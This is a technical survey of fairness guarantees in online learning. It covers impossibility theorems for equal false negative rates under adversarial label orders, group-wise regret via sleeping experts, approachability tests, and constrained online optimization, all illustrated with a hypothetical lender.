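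The change between the two phases is an example of label shift, which *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) defines as a change in how common each label is, while people with a given label and group keep the same features. Here the share of repayers rises from 25% to 75%, and the predictors treat repayers and non-payers as before. Label shift would do no harm if it affected both groups equally, because their repayers would still arrive at the same times.

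Monitoring recent decisions would not reveal the problem either, because the large disparity in Theorem 1 accumulates without appearing in any single period. In the first half, group B has no repayers to compare with group A's, and in the second half the two rates are equal. *Online Fairness-Aware Learning with Imbalanced Data Streams* (2021), a study of classifiers trained on streams of records, recommends tracking fairness from the beginning of the stream because disparities too small to notice at any one time can accumulate.

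This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the total disappears or reverses within the parts. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) gives the best-known example. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, although most departments admitted women at a higher rate than men. Women applied more often to the departments that rejected most applicants. In Theorem 1, the parts are phases instead of departments.

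The gap in Theorem 1 is more than an artefact of adding up the two halves, even though the lender treats both groups alike at every moment. Group A's applicants were equally creditworthy in both halves, and hᵤ was always the better predictor for them, with an error of 25% against 50%. The lender rejected their repayers in the first half only because nobody in group B was repaying. In *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts*, Blum and Lykouris (2019) object to making predictions worse for one group merely to create balance, and ask instead that each group do nearly as well as under the best rule available for it. Group A would have a complaint even under this standard, because its overall error was 37.5% when a rule with an error of 25% was available.

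### Theorem 2: using the group does not help in general

A lender that is allowed to use group membership could avoid the gap in this particular sequence. It could follow hᵤ for group A from the start, reject everyone in group B until its members begin to repay, and then follow hᵤ for group B too. Both false negative rates would then be near 25%.

Running an ordinary low-regret algorithm separately for each group would not achieve this, though. For group B, hₙ is about 500 mistakes ahead of hᵤ at the halfway point. After that, hᵤ gains 3/4 of a mistake per applicant, so a lender that follows whichever predictor has the better record would keep rejecting group B for another 667 applicants or so. Group B's false negative rate would be about 50% and group A's 25%, which reverses the direction of the gap. (The groups' total error rates would both be 25%, and Blum and colleagues could guarantee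 this weaker kind of equality.)

Theorem 2 shows that no cleverer use of group membership works for every sequence if one group makes up less than 49% of applicants. The adversary is now adaptive and chooses each label after seeing the probabilities the lender is about to use. The two predictors are hₙ, which rejects everyone, and hₚ, which accepts everyone. Group A is the minority.

The first phase lasts about 1% of the rounds. During this phase, every applicant from group B is a non-payer. The adversary sends a repayer from group A only when the lender's current probability of rejecting a group A applicant is above about 99%. Otherwise, the group A applicant is a non-payer.

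The lender cannot avoid a high false negative rate by keeping its probability of rejection below 99%. If it did so nearly all the time, almost everyone would be a non-payer and hₙ would make almost no mistakes, while the lender would wrongly accept at least 1% of group A. Blum and colleagues chose the constants so that the lender's mistakes would then exceed hₙ's by an amount proportional to T. The adversary would keep sending only non-payers, so the lender could never close this gap. A lender with low regret must therefore sometimes reject with a probability of at least 99%, and group A's false negative rate is about 99% or higher.

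In the second phase, which takes up the other 99% of rounds, everyone in group B repays and nobody in group A does. Predictor hₚ is now wrong only about the minority. To match it, the lender must accept a large share of group B, which lowers that group's false negative rate. Group A has no more repayers, so its rate cannot fall.

If the minority's share is b, the theorem rules out any guarantee that the gap will stay below (0.49 − 0.99b)/(1 − b). This figure is lower than it needs to be because the proof allows hₚ an error of 49% in the second phase regardless of b. Replacing 49% with b in that step gives a gap of 0.99 − (b + 0.01)/(1 − b).

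| Minority's share of applicants | Gap in the theorem | Gap using the actual share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| 25% | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 40% | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| 49% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The argument fails when the groups are equally large. Accepting everyone in the second phase is then wrong half of the time, and so is rejecting everyone. A lender could reject all of group B's repayers without falling behind hₚ, and both groups would have a false negative rate near 100%.

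Blum and colleagues did not optimise their constants, but they state that the result cannot extend to groups of equal size with equally many repayers and non-payers. They did not resolve whether a lender that uses group membership can be fair in composition in these cases. Theorem 1 does not answer this question because it applies only to lenders that ignore group membership.

### How much the theorems show

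NeurIPS (2018), the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, published the paper's reviews. One reviewer suggested a weaker adversary, such as one that draws labels from a distribution. Another wanted a single real-world example that fits the setting, and a third regretted the lack of experiments.

The first objection applies mainly to Theorem 2. Its adversary sends creditworthy members of the minority, group A, just when the lender is about to reject them, and it is hard to think of a lending market that behaves like this. The number of people affected may also be tiny. The proof guarantees only that group A's repayers in the first phase make up about one in 10,000 of its members. If there are a million applicants and a quarter of them belong to group A, that is about 25 people. This satisfies the definition because 25 in a million is a constant share, but few regulators would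 judge a lender on so few cases.

Theorem 1 is harder to dismiss. Its labels already come from a distribution within each phase, and that distribution changes only once. A recession that stops one group's repayments, followed by a recovery, would have the same structure. A change from no repayments to full repayment is extreme, but the argument also works for milder ones. Suppose group A's repayment rate stays at 50%, group B's rises by the amount shown, and hᵤ is again only just less accurate than hₙ in the first half:

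| Group B's repayment rate, first half to second half | Error of hᵤ | False negative rate, A / B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 100% | 25% | 62.5% / 25% | 37.5 points |
| 20% to 80% | 35% | 67.5% / 48% | 19.5 points |
| 40% to 60% | 45% | 72.5% / 67% | 5.5 points |

The theorem describes the limit of very many rounds, and its constants are poor. To guarantee a gap of 0.30, the proof requires √ε to be about 0.002 and more than ten billion applicants to make Hedge's regret bound small enough. A gap appears with far fewer applicants. Suppose the lender runs Hedge on the sequence in Theorem 1 with step size √(ln d / (2T)). If hᵤ errs 30% of the time, a calculation from the average losses gives a gap of about 18 percentage points with 8,000 applicants. With a million applicants and an error rate of 27%, the gap is about 31 points.

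### Which requirement to relax

The formula for the gap suggests three ways to avoid the impossibility result. One is to assume again that applicants are independent draws from one distribution, so that both groups' repayers arrive at the same rate throughout. Sun and colleagues study this case for predictors that are not already fair. Their algorithm keeps separate weights for each combination of group and label. The lender does not know the label when it decides, so the algorithm chooses at random between the two sets of weights for the applicant's group, with probabilities that balance fairness and regret.

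On the Adult income data, their algorithm had a gap in false negative rates of 0.08, compared with 0.17 for separate Hedge algorithms in each group, and its average regret was only 0.01 higher. The guaranteed bound on the gap is looser than this result suggests because it includes terms for the unfairness of the original predictors. On artificial data with very uneven predictors, the gaps were still about 0.18 and 0.19.

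The lender could instead give up low regret. In Theorem 1, a lender that always uses hᵤ is fair on every sequence, because hᵤ is fair in isolation. If group B starts to repay after the halfway point, hᵤ is the best predictor and the lender has no regret. If everyone stops repaying at that point, hᵤ has an error of 25% and hₙ has an error of 12.5%, so the lender makes twice as many mistakes as it would have made with hₙ.

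*Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach with a separate program that monitors a classifier's decisions and overrides some of them. For a fixed number of decisions, the program finds the overrides with the lowest expected cost that keep the groups' rates within a tolerance on every run. A wrong estimate of who will arrive raises the cost of the overrides but does not weaken the fairness guarantee. This does not contradict Blum and colleagues' result, because the program has no limit on how much accuracy it may lose and could, if necessary, accept everyone.

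The remaining option is to change the fairness measure. The false negative rate counts only people with positive labels. Because the adversary in these theorems controls the labels, it can choose which rounds count toward each group's rate. Demographic parity compares acceptance rates among all applicants, regardless of label. If groups arrive at random and each round's rule accepts them at equal rates, the adversary cannot create a gap by reordering the labels.

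Chzhen, Giraud and Stoltz (2021), in *A Unified Approach to Fair Online Learning via Blackwell Approachability*, give a general test of whether a learning goal is compatible with a group constraint when features and groups are drawn independently from round to round but an opponent picks the outcomes. For example, parity is compatible with calibration across the whole population, but not in general with calibration within each group. *Fairness with Exponential Weights* (2024) guarantees both exact parity in every round and a regret bound, without assuming anything about how the applicants or losses arise.

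However, parity has the same weaknesses here as in the batch setting. A lender that adopts it to avoid Theorem 1 no longer promises equal treatment to the people who would repay.

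## Guarantees that survive an adversarial order

Demographic parity and "equalized error rates", a criterion proposed by Blum and colleagues, are both alternatives to equalized odds when an adversary chooses the labels. Equalized error rates requires the same share of wrong decisions in each group, counting both wrongful rejections and loans to people who default. The share is taken over all applicants in the group, whatever their label.

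### A separate learner for each group

The lender again starts with d predictors that are fair in isolation, which now means that each has the same error rate in every group. By Theorem 3 of Blum and colleagues, the lender can have low regret and keep the groups' error rates within any chosen gap α of each other. To do this, the lender runs a separate copy of multiplicative weights for each group and updates each copy only when a member of that group applies. The adversary may choose both the order of the groups and the labels.

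The proof requires each group's copy of the learner to do nearly as well as the best predictor for that group, which is the usual regret bound, and also not much better. Each copy's error rate is then close to that of its group's best predictor. Every predictor has the same error rate in all groups, so the lowest error rate is also the same in all groups, and the copies' error rates must be close to each other.

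Multiplicative weights cannot have a lower total expected cost than the best predictor. Let C be the best predictor's total cost and η the step size. No predictor ends with more weight than the best one, so the final total weight is at most d × (1 − η)^C. In a round where the learner's expected cost is F, the total weight is multiplied by at least (1 − η)^F. If the learner's expected costs added up to less than C, the final total weight would exceed d × (1 − η)^C, which contradicts the upper bound.

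Blum and colleagues used a slightly looser version of this bound. *Best-Case Lower Bounds in Online Learning* (Guzmán, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2021) used the exact bound and extended the idea to step sizes that shrink over time. The table shows how many members the smallest group needs for each bound to guarantee a gap of at most 0.05.

| Version | What the lender must know in advance | 2 predictors | 1,000 predictors |
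|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed step, original bound | The target gap | 10,000 | 99,000 |
| Fixed step, exact bound | The size of each group | 280 | 2,800 |
| Shrinking step | Nothing | 620 | 6,200 |

With a shrinking step size, the learner can beat the best predictor by only about ½√(T ln d) over T rounds. This bound holds at every point in the sequence, so the lender can also promise fairness at every point, provided that the predictors are fair throughout. Guzmán and colleagues consider fairness at every point more natural than a check at the end, which a predictor could pass even if all its mistakes in one group came in the first half.

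Predictors that are fair in this sense may be hard to find. Chzhen and colleagues call the assumption heavy and "of limited interest". At the hypothetical bank, accepting everyone satisfies equalized odds exactly, but it errs on 67% of experienced applicants and 90% of young ones. If the predictors' error rates differ between groups by up to κ, the guaranteed gap grows from α to α + κ. For the rule that accepts everyone, κ is 0.23.

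Equal error rates also permit treatment that equalized odds would forbid. Blum and colleagues give the example of a racist admissions officer who faces two ethnic groups of equal size, with half the students in each group qualified. If the officer admits everyone from one group and nobody from the other, the error rate is 50% in both groups, but the false negative rate is 0% in the first and 100% in the second.

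### One shared learner, and learners that adapt too well

Theorem 4 shows why the groups need separate copies. Suppose that, at any time, one of two predictors is right about everyone and the other is wrong about everyone. The last column gives the expected number of mistakes for a single copy of multiplicative weights with a step size of √(ln d / (2T)).

| Applicants | Group | Correct predictor | Mistakes by the shared learner |
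|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2,000 | A | f₁ | 105 |
| 2,001 to 4,000 | B | f₂ | 1,895 |
| 4,001 to 6,000 | A | f₂ | 105 |
| 6,001 to 8,000 | B | f₁ | 1,895 |

Each predictor errs on about half of each group. The shared learner quickly finds the right predictor while group A is applying, and group B arrives just as that predictor starts to fail. By the time f₂ has caught up with f₁, group A is back. The learner's error is about 5% for group A and 95% for group B, although its total regret is only about one mistake. A separate copy for each group would give both an error of about 50%, so equality would require a much higher error rate for group A.

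Running a separate copy of the learner for each group is not enough if the learner adapts too well. Some algorithms have low "shifting regret", which means they do nearly as well as the best sequence of predictors with a few switches. Theorem 5 uses two predictors. Group A arrives first, and in each round the adversary makes the predictor that the learner favours wrong and the other one right, so the learner errs at least half the time. Group B arrives next. One predictor is wrong in every round until it has made as many errors as it did on group A, and then the same happens with the other. Each predictor is fair in isolation because its error rate is the same on both groups. But a learner that tracks the switch makes almost no mistakes on group B, so its error rates on the two groups differ by close to 50 percentage points.

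Multiplicative weights avoids this outcome because it cannot exploit the switch. Guzmán and colleagues showed that many other adaptive algorithms have a similar limit, including some whose step size depends on the best predictor's losses so far. The limit disappears when an algorithm replaces each curved loss function with a linear approximation, a common way to save computation. In their example, the outcomes are all 0 in the first half and all 1 in the second, and the loss is half the squared error. The best constant forecast has an average loss of 1/8, and the algorithm using the approximation has an average loss at least 3/64 lower in the long run. For a lender choosing among predictors at random, the expected loss is already linear in the probabilities, so the approximation changes nothing.

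### Low regret in every group at once

The lender can also drop equality and aim for low regret within each group, the standard that Blum and Lykouris prefer. If the groups don't overlap, running a separate learner for each one achieves this. If they do overlap, a young woman, for example, belongs to both "young" and "women", and the two learners may make different predictions for her.

Blum and Lykouris solve this with "sleeping experts", which are predictors that make predictions only in some rounds. The lender makes a copy of every predictor for each group, and each copy is awake only when a member of its group applies. When a young woman applies, the copies for young people, for women and for the whole population are awake, and the lender follows one of them at random. The recommended algorithm, AdaNormalHedge, gives more weight to copies that would have saved the lender more mistakes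 if it had followed them whenever they were awake. A copy that would have done clearly worse than the lender gets no weight.

The regret for group g is then of order √(T(g) × ln N), where T(g) is the number of applicants from the group and N is the number of copies. With 1,000 predictors, copied once for each of 20 groups and once for the whole population, N is 21,000. If the constant factor is 1, the learner makes at most about 315 more mistakes on a group of 10,000 people than the group's best predictor would, or about 3 per 100 members. For a group of 160, the bound is about 40 more mistakes, or 25 per 100.

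An algorithm can have low regret in each group and still treat the groups differently. Suppose the bank can either reject everyone or use rule B from the earlier table, which has a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 30% in both groups.

| | Experienced | Young |
|---|---|---|
| Error of rejecting everyone | 33% | 10% |
| Error of rule B | 30% | 30% |
| Better choice for the group | Rule B | Reject everyone |
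| Resulting acceptance rate | 43% | 0% |
| Resulting false negative rate | 30% | 100% |

Both predictors satisfy equalized odds, and making the better choice for each group gives zero regret in both groups. But the bank now turns away all 200 young people who would have repaid. Young applicants even have the lower error rate, because most of them would default. Blum and Lykouris intend the guarantee for cases where each group wants accurate decisions, such as a medical treatment that harms people who do not need it. The guarantee suits lending only if default harms borrowers enough that they too would prefer accuracy to acceptance.

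Blum and Lykouris proved that when groups overlap, it can be impossible to minimise the average of the false positive and false negative rates in every group at once, even on fixed data. Minimising this average instead of each group's total errors would be one way to try to protect the repayers. For example, suppose 100 people with identical features belong to two groups, and 50 of them would repay. The first group also contains 450 people who clearly will not repay, and the second contains 450 who clearly will.

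| Decision on the 100 shared people | Average of the two rates, first group | Average of the two rates, second group |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 5% | 50% |
| Reject | 50% | 5% |
| Accept with probability ½ | 27.5% | 27.5% |

A wrongly rejected repayer counts heavily in the first group, where repayers are scarce, and lightly in the second. Accepting the same people is therefore better for one group, and rejecting them is better for the other. If we count total errors instead, either decision makes 50 mistakes in each group, so there is no conflict.

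Blum and Lykouris also interpret low group regret as a guarantee that no group would gain much by leaving to set up its own lender. The usual sleeping-experts algorithms do not prevent a different problem, which is that a group might gain by hiding one of its predictors from the lender. Running a separate learner for every intersection of groups prevents this, but 20 groups can have about a million intersections.

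The method extends to lenders who see labels only for accepted applicants, and it does not need the fixed distribution that Bechavod and colleagues needed. Blum and Lykouris count each label the lender obtains as one mistake, and give three ways to decide when to obtain one. G is the number of groups. The examples have a million applicants, 10,000 of them in the group concerned, and omit constants and logarithms.

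| When the lender explores | Regret for the group | With 3 groups | With 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately in each intersection of groups | 2^(G/3) × T(g)^(2/3) | 930 | 47,000 |
| Once in every T^(1/3) applicants | T^(1/6) × T(g)^(1/2) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| At a pace set by the sizes of the groups | G × T(g)^(3/4) | 3,000 | 20,000 |

A regret bound above 10,000 guarantees nothing for a group of 10,000 applicants. Exploring once in every T^(1/3) applicants looks best here, but its regret depends on the total number of applicants, so it guarantees nothing for a group of 100. When obtaining labels carries this penalty, no method can improve on the order T(g)^(2/3), which is about 460 in the example. Blum and Lykouris left open whether a method can achieve this order without treating every intersection of groups separately.

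### Groups too numerous to list

Sleeping experts need a weight for every pair of a group and a predictor, which is impossible if the predictors are all small decision trees and the groups are all combinations of many attributes. For subgroup fairness on fixed data, an oracle that searches for the best pair made it unnecessary to list them all. But against an adversary that controls everything, no algorithm that relies on an oracle can make average regret vanish in much less time than the square root of the number of options, which is about a billion steps for 2⁶⁰ options.

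Deng, Hsu and Liu (2024), in *Group-wise oracle-efficient algorithms for online multi-group learning*, therefore limit the adversary's choice of applicants but not of labels. No kind of applicant can be more than 1/σ times as common as in a reference population from which the lender can sample. If σ is 1, applicants are independent draws from that population, and as σ approaches zero the adversary can send almost anyone. The regret in every group is of order √(dT/σ), where d is now the VC dimension, a measure of the richness of the groups and predictors. For a million applicants and d = 10, this is about 3,200 when σ is 1 and 32,000 when σ is 0.01, ignoring logarithmic factors.

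*Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) removes the need for a reference population when applicants are drawn independently from one unknown distribution, even if the labels are adversarial. Blum and colleagues proved equalized odds impossible in essentially this setting, so low regret in every group can be achieved even where equal false negative rates cannot.

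The algorithm is again a game. An opponent names a group and a predictor, and earns the number of mistakes the lender would have avoided by using that predictor on members of that group. The opponent chooses pairs by Follow the Perturbed Leader, using the oracle. Each round has three steps:

1. The lender draws many pairs from the opponent's current distribution.
2. When an applicant arrives, the lender keeps only the pairs whose group includes that person.
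3. The lender picks one of these at random and follows its predictor.

The lender's decision has the same distribution as the advice of a random pair that applies to this person, so the opponent's average gain over the drawn pairs is zero whatever the label. Since the opponent has low regret, no fixed pair could have earned much more than the opponent did, so no predictor would have done much better than the lender for any group.

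Okoroafor's regret bound is of order √(Td), up to logarithms, and holds for all groups at once with high probability, while Deng and colleagues' bound holds on average for each group separately. But the logarithms in Okoroafor's bound are large. With d = 10 and the unspecified constant set to 1, the bound exceeds the number of applicants, T, until T reaches about a billion. The algorithm makes T + 1 oracle calls per round, or about 100 million calls for 10,000 applicants. The bound also depends on the total number of applicants, so it is weak for small groups.

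The oracle may be hard to build. Okoroafor proved that finding the best pair of group and predictor can be NP-hard even when finding the best group alone and the best predictor alone are both fast. If each applicant belongs to at most k groups that the lender can list, an oracle for predictors is enough, although this result covers only the batch setting. Reaching an accuracy of ε takes at most 2k/ε calls to that oracle. For groups defined by all combinations of ten yes-or-no attributes, k is 1,024, so an accuracy of 0.05 takes at most about 41,000 calls.

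### A general test for combinations of goals

The compatibility test of Chzhen and colleagues is based on David Blackwell's 1956 theory of approachability. The lender keeps a list of running averages, such as its average gain over each alternative and its average forecast in each group. The lender's goals define a target region for this list. The region must be closed and convex, so a mixture of any two acceptable lists is also acceptable.

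Blackwell's condition is that, for every rule the opponent could announce for choosing outcomes, the lender has a response whose expected result lies in the region. If this holds, the lender can steer its averages into the region even when the opponent announces nothing. Otherwise, the opponent can keep the averages away by always using a rule that has no such response. In each round, the lender finds the point of the region nearest its current averages and chooses the decision that best pushes them towards it in the worst case.

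Equal false negative rates do not define a convex region. In the two-phase impossibility example, each phase was fair but their average was not. Demographic parity does define a convex region, because the labels do not affect the denominators of the rates it compares.

Parity and low regret together pass the test if the benchmark is the best single decision applied to everyone. After the opponent announces a rule, the lender can respond with that decision, which gives zero regret and treats the groups identically. The same argument works for a list of predictors that each satisfy parity. It fails if the best predictor violates parity, because the lender may then have to give up accuracy to satisfy it.

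Chzhen and colleagues pair parity with calibration. They prove the two compatible across the whole population by having the lender give everyone the same forecast, equal to the overall repayment rate. Parity and calibration can therefore be compatible even when the forecast does not help the lender tell applicants apart.

Calibration within each group is harder when the lender cannot see the group. The trade-off depends on the total variation distance V between the groups' features, which is the largest difference in how common any set of features is in the two groups. V is 0 if the features have the same distribution in both and 1 if they never overlap. If the lender allows a parity gap δ of at most V, the lowest calibration error it can guarantee, summed over the two groups, is

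V − δ if the opponent cannot see the group, and 1 − δ if it can.

Forecasts on a grid of N values can add up to 1/N to these figures. With V = 0.4 and a fine grid, the frontier is:

| Permitted parity gap | Calibration error, opponent cannot see the group | Calibration error, opponent sees the group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |

An opponent that sees the group can make everyone in one group repay and everyone in the other default. A lender that forecasts 50% for everyone satisfies parity, but its errors of 0.5 in each group add up to 1. To reduce this error, it must use features to guess the group, which makes its forecasts differ between groups. The lender does not need to know V beforehand, because it can estimate the distribution of features as applicants arrive.

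The same opponent can prevent low regret in both groups at once. If one group always defaults, the other always repays, and their features are identical, a lender that accepts with probability q is wrong about a share q of the first group and 1 − q of the second, while the best fixed decision for each group makes no mistakes. The lender can avoid this if it sees the group or can infer it from the features.

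A similar result holds for equal error rates. If V exceeds ε/(½ − ε), a lender that cannot see the group can be forced to choose between low regret and an error-rate gap of at most ε. This threshold is about 0.11 when ε is 0.05. A lender that sees the group can achieve both goals if the available decisions are fair in isolation, in line with Theorem 3 of Blum and colleagues.

All of these answers require each applicant's features and group to be drawn together from one distribution, independently of other applicants. Otherwise, parity can fail even when the lender treats everyone in a round alike. If only young people apply while the lender accepts 20% of applicants, and only experienced people apply after it raises the rate to 80%, the two groups' acceptance rates differ by 60 percentage points.

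## Constraints that change from round to round

When an adversary chooses who applies, the effect of a decision on the gap between groups depends on who has just applied. The constraint therefore changes from round to round, unlike the fixed constraints of the 2018 method.

Research on long-term constraints studies this problem in a general form. In round t, the lender chooses a policy πₜ, such as the probabilities of following each of several predictors. It then learns a loss function fₜ and a constraint function gₜ, both of which it can evaluate for any policy. The policy violates the constraint if gₜ(πₜ) is positive and satisfies it with slack if gₜ(πₜ) is negative. The lender wants low regret and a total violation that grows more slowly than the number of rounds T.

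Researchers measure total violation in two ways. The lenient measure sums all the values gₜ(πₜ), so slack in one round can offset a violation in another. The strict measure sums only the positive values, so nothing can offset a violation.

### Why no algorithm can match the best fixed choice

The natural benchmark is the best fixed policy that satisfies the constraint over all rounds combined, even if it breaks the constraint in some of them. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009), in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, proved that in general no algorithm can match it. Their proof uses a small game in which, each round, the learner is either bold or cautious and the opponent simultaneously makes the round easy or strict.

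| | Easy round | Strict round |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | Reward 1, constraint −1 | Reward 1, constraint +1 |
| Cautious | Reward 0, constraint −1 | Reward −1, constraint −1 |

The constraint values must average zero or less in the long run. If at most half of the rounds are strict, a learner could have been bold in every round and earned an average reward of 1. If every round is strict, it could have been bold only half of the time, for an average reward of 0. When the share q of strict rounds is above one half, the best fixed mix is to be bold with probability 1/(2q), which earns an average of 1/2 + 1/(2q) − q per round.

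The opponent repeats two steps:

1. Make every round strict until the learner has been bold in at most 3/4 of all rounds so far.
2. Make the same number of rounds easy.

Step 1 always ends, because a learner facing strict rounds forever could satisfy the constraint only by being bold about half of the time. When step 2 ends, half of all rounds have been strict, so a learner that was always bold would have met the constraint and earned 1 per round. The actual learner was bold in at most 3/4 of the rounds up to the end of step 1, and those rounds make up at least half of all rounds so far. Even if it was bold in every round of step 2, its overall share of bold choices is at most 7/8, and so is its average reward. This shortfall of at least 1/8 recurs at the end of every cycle.

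The proof requires the learner to meet the constraint at all late times, but the problem remains even if the learner only has to meet it at a single known deadline. Suppose the same game has 4,000 strict rounds, followed by 4,000 rounds that are each strict with a fixed probability.

| Probability of a strict round in the second half | Total reward of the best fixed mix | Share of bold choices in the first half that can match it |
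|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6,873 | 86% to 91% |
| 50% | 3,333 | 42% to 67% |

The ranges do not overlap, and the learner cannot tell during the first half which case it faces. Even if it learns the probability at the halfway point and plays perfectly afterwards, it falls at least 500 short in one of the two cases. The shortfall grows in proportion to T.

Mannor and colleagues also showed that a learner in this game can guarantee an average reward of 1 − q, which is 1/2 when half of the rounds are strict. In general, a learner can guarantee the highest convex function of the opponent's frequencies that never exceeds the reward of the best fixed mix. With a single constraint, no algorithm can guarantee more.

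The difficulty disappears when the constraint depends only on the learner's choice. The earlier positive results on parity fit this case, because the opponent picked only the labels and could not change a policy's expected acceptance rates.

### Comparing with policies that never break a constraint

The most common workaround is a weaker benchmark that includes only policies with gₜ(π) ≤ 0 in every round. This requires at least one such policy to exist. The lender may still break constraints while it learns.

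Sarkar and Sinha (2025), in *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, build on a 2024 algorithm by Sinha and Rahul Vaze that runs gradient descent on a penalised loss:

fₜ(π) + λ exp(λQ) × max(gₜ(π), 0)

Q is the total violation so far on the strict measure, and λ is a small number. The factor λ exp(λQ) has the same role as a multiplier in the 2018 game, but it comes from a formula instead of a constraint player running Hedge. The proof tracks the potential exp(λQ) − 1. After suitable scaling of the losses and constraints, it has four steps:

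1. In each round, the potential rises by at most the penalty that the lender pays.
2. A benchmark policy never breaks a constraint, so it never pays a penalty. The lender's regret on the penalised losses is therefore at least its ordinary regret plus the final potential.
3. Gradient descent keeps the regret on the penalised losses below about √T plus half of the potential. The ordinary regret plus the other half of the potential is therefore at most about √T.
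4. Regret cannot be lower than −T/2, so the potential is at most of order T. Because the potential grows exponentially with λQ, the violation Q is at most of order (log T)/λ, and λ is about 1/√T.

Step 2 fails for a policy that satisfies the constraint only in total across rounds, because the policy would be penalized in the rounds where it breaks the constraint and nothing in the other rounds would offset those penalties.

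The 2024 algorithm must be given T in advance, and its violation bound is of order √T log T even after a few rounds. Sarkar and Sinha let λ shrink over time. Their "anytime" algorithm has regret and violation both of order √t, up to logarithms, after every round t. Such a guarantee would suit a lender that a regulator may inspect without notice. However, the logarithms are large, and with the paper's constants, the bound on violation exceeds the largest possible violation until about four million rounds have passed.

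Another algorithm takes a gradient step and then moves to the nearest policy that satisfies every constraint seen so far. *Breaking the O(√T) Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier while Achieving O(√T) Static Regret* (Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze, 2026) proves that its total violation is of order T^(1/3) when a policy has two adjustable numbers. Researchers had widely believed that violation of order √T was unavoidable when regret is of order √T. In the proof, the permitted policies form a two-dimensional region, and each new constraint that forces a move cuts a piece off it. A wide cut removes a lot of area and a narrow one shortens the perimeter, so the total distance moved is limited.

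They also conjectured that the total violation stays below a constant in two dimensions, but four months later they disproved this for the same algorithm. *Lower Bound on the Cumulative Constraint Violation for the OGD+Projection algorithm* (Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze, 2026) constructs a case in d dimensions with violation of order T^((d−1)/(2d)). This is T^(1/4) for d = 2 and approaches √T as d grows. The known upper bound for any dimension is of order √T. A different algorithm might still do better, because the best general lower bound on violation depends only on d and does not grow with T.

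If the constraint functions are independent draws from one distribution, the learner can be compared with a larger set of policies. Yu, Lee and Lee (2026), in *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition*, use policies that satisfy the constraint in expectation, even if they break it in many rounds. The losses may still be adversarial. Earlier algorithms for this setting needed some policy to satisfy the constraint with a margin ε, and their violation bound grew as 1/ε. The algorithm in this paper does not need a margin.

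A lender faces a harder task if it must never violate a constraint, even one it doesn't know. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) studies this task for a constraint that stays the same over time.

### Keeping a fraction of the best reward

A second approach keeps the natural benchmark but guarantees only part of its reward. In *A Unifying Framework for Online Optimization with Long-Term Constraints*, Castiglioni, Celli and colleagues (2022) guarantee a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of that reward, minus a term of order √T/ρ. Here ρ is the largest margin by which some mixture of policies satisfies every constraint in every round, where constraint values lie between −1 and 1. The guaranteed fraction is one half if ρ is 1, one fifth if ρ is 0.25 and less than one twentieth if ρ is 0.05.

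Their algorithm starts with a game between a learner and a constraint player with capped multipliers, much like the 2018 game. If the total violation grows so large that the learner needs the remaining rounds to offset it, the algorithm enters a recovery phase, in which it ignores rewards for the rest of the run and tries to satisfy the constraints by as wide a margin as possible. The algorithm must be given a lower bound on ρ in advance, because an adversary can offer a wide margin in the early rounds and a narrow one later.

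*Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026), a paper on bandit problems, discusses the trade-off between regret and violation and still describes this fraction as the best known result when both losses and constraints are adversarial.

### One forecast for many decision makers

The algorithms described so far each serve one lender. *Dynamic Regret Bounds for Online Omniprediction with Long Term Constraints* (Bechavod, Lu and Roth, 2025) uses a central forecaster that announces a prediction of each round's outcome to many decision makers, who may have different goals and constraints. Each decision maker rules out the actions that would break a constraint if the prediction were correct, then takes the best remaining action.

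This works if the forecasts have no systematic error on the rounds in which a decision maker takes a particular action, or on the rounds in which a particular action is predicted to violate a constraint. In the first set of rounds, the predicted violation is never positive, so the actual total violation is small. In the second set, if a benchmark action satisfies every constraint with a margin λ, each round that wrongly rules it out adds more than λ to the forecast error. The total error is small, so this happens rarely.

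Mannor and colleagues had used a similar strategy in 2009, but it required fully calibrated forecasts, which nobody then knew how to compute efficiently. The 2025 method needs forecasts with correct averages only on the rounds that affect decisions. It can also compete with a benchmark that changes its action Δ times, with regret of order √(TΔ) for a fixed number of actions. Each of the benchmark's actions must satisfy the constraints only while it is in use.

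The table compares these bounds, without constants and logarithms.

| Result | Benchmark satisfies the constraints | Regret | Violation | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarkar and Sinha | In every round | √t at every t | √t at every t | Strict |
| Projection, two dimensions | In every round | √T | T^(1/3) | Strict |
| Projection, any dimension | In every round | √T | √T | Strict |
| Yu and colleagues | In expectation, with independent constraints | √T | √T | Lenient |
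| Omniprediction | In every round, with margin T^(−1/4) | √T | √T | Lenient |
| Omniprediction | In every round, with no margin | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) | Lenient |
| Castiglioni and colleagues | In total | Only a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of the reward | √T/ρ | Lenient |

### Demographic parity with one applicant per round

Castiglioni and colleagues left fairness constraints for future work, and none of the other papers works out what its bounds imply for demographic parity. The derivation below is original and uses only definitions from these papers.

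Let pₐ be the known share of applicants who belong to group a, and let π(xₜ) be the probability of accepting the applicant in round t, who has features xₜ and belongs to group Aₜ. The parity constraint for group a is then

gₜ(π) = π(xₜ) × (1{Aₜ = a}/pₐ − 1)

If applicants arrive in the stated proportions, the average of the first term is the group's acceptance rate and the average of the second is the overall rate. The average of gₜ is then the difference between these two rates, which parity limits. With two equal groups, accepting a member of group a adds 1 to the sum of gₜ, and accepting anyone else subtracts 1. A tolerance of 0.05 requires the average to lie between −0.05 and 0.05.

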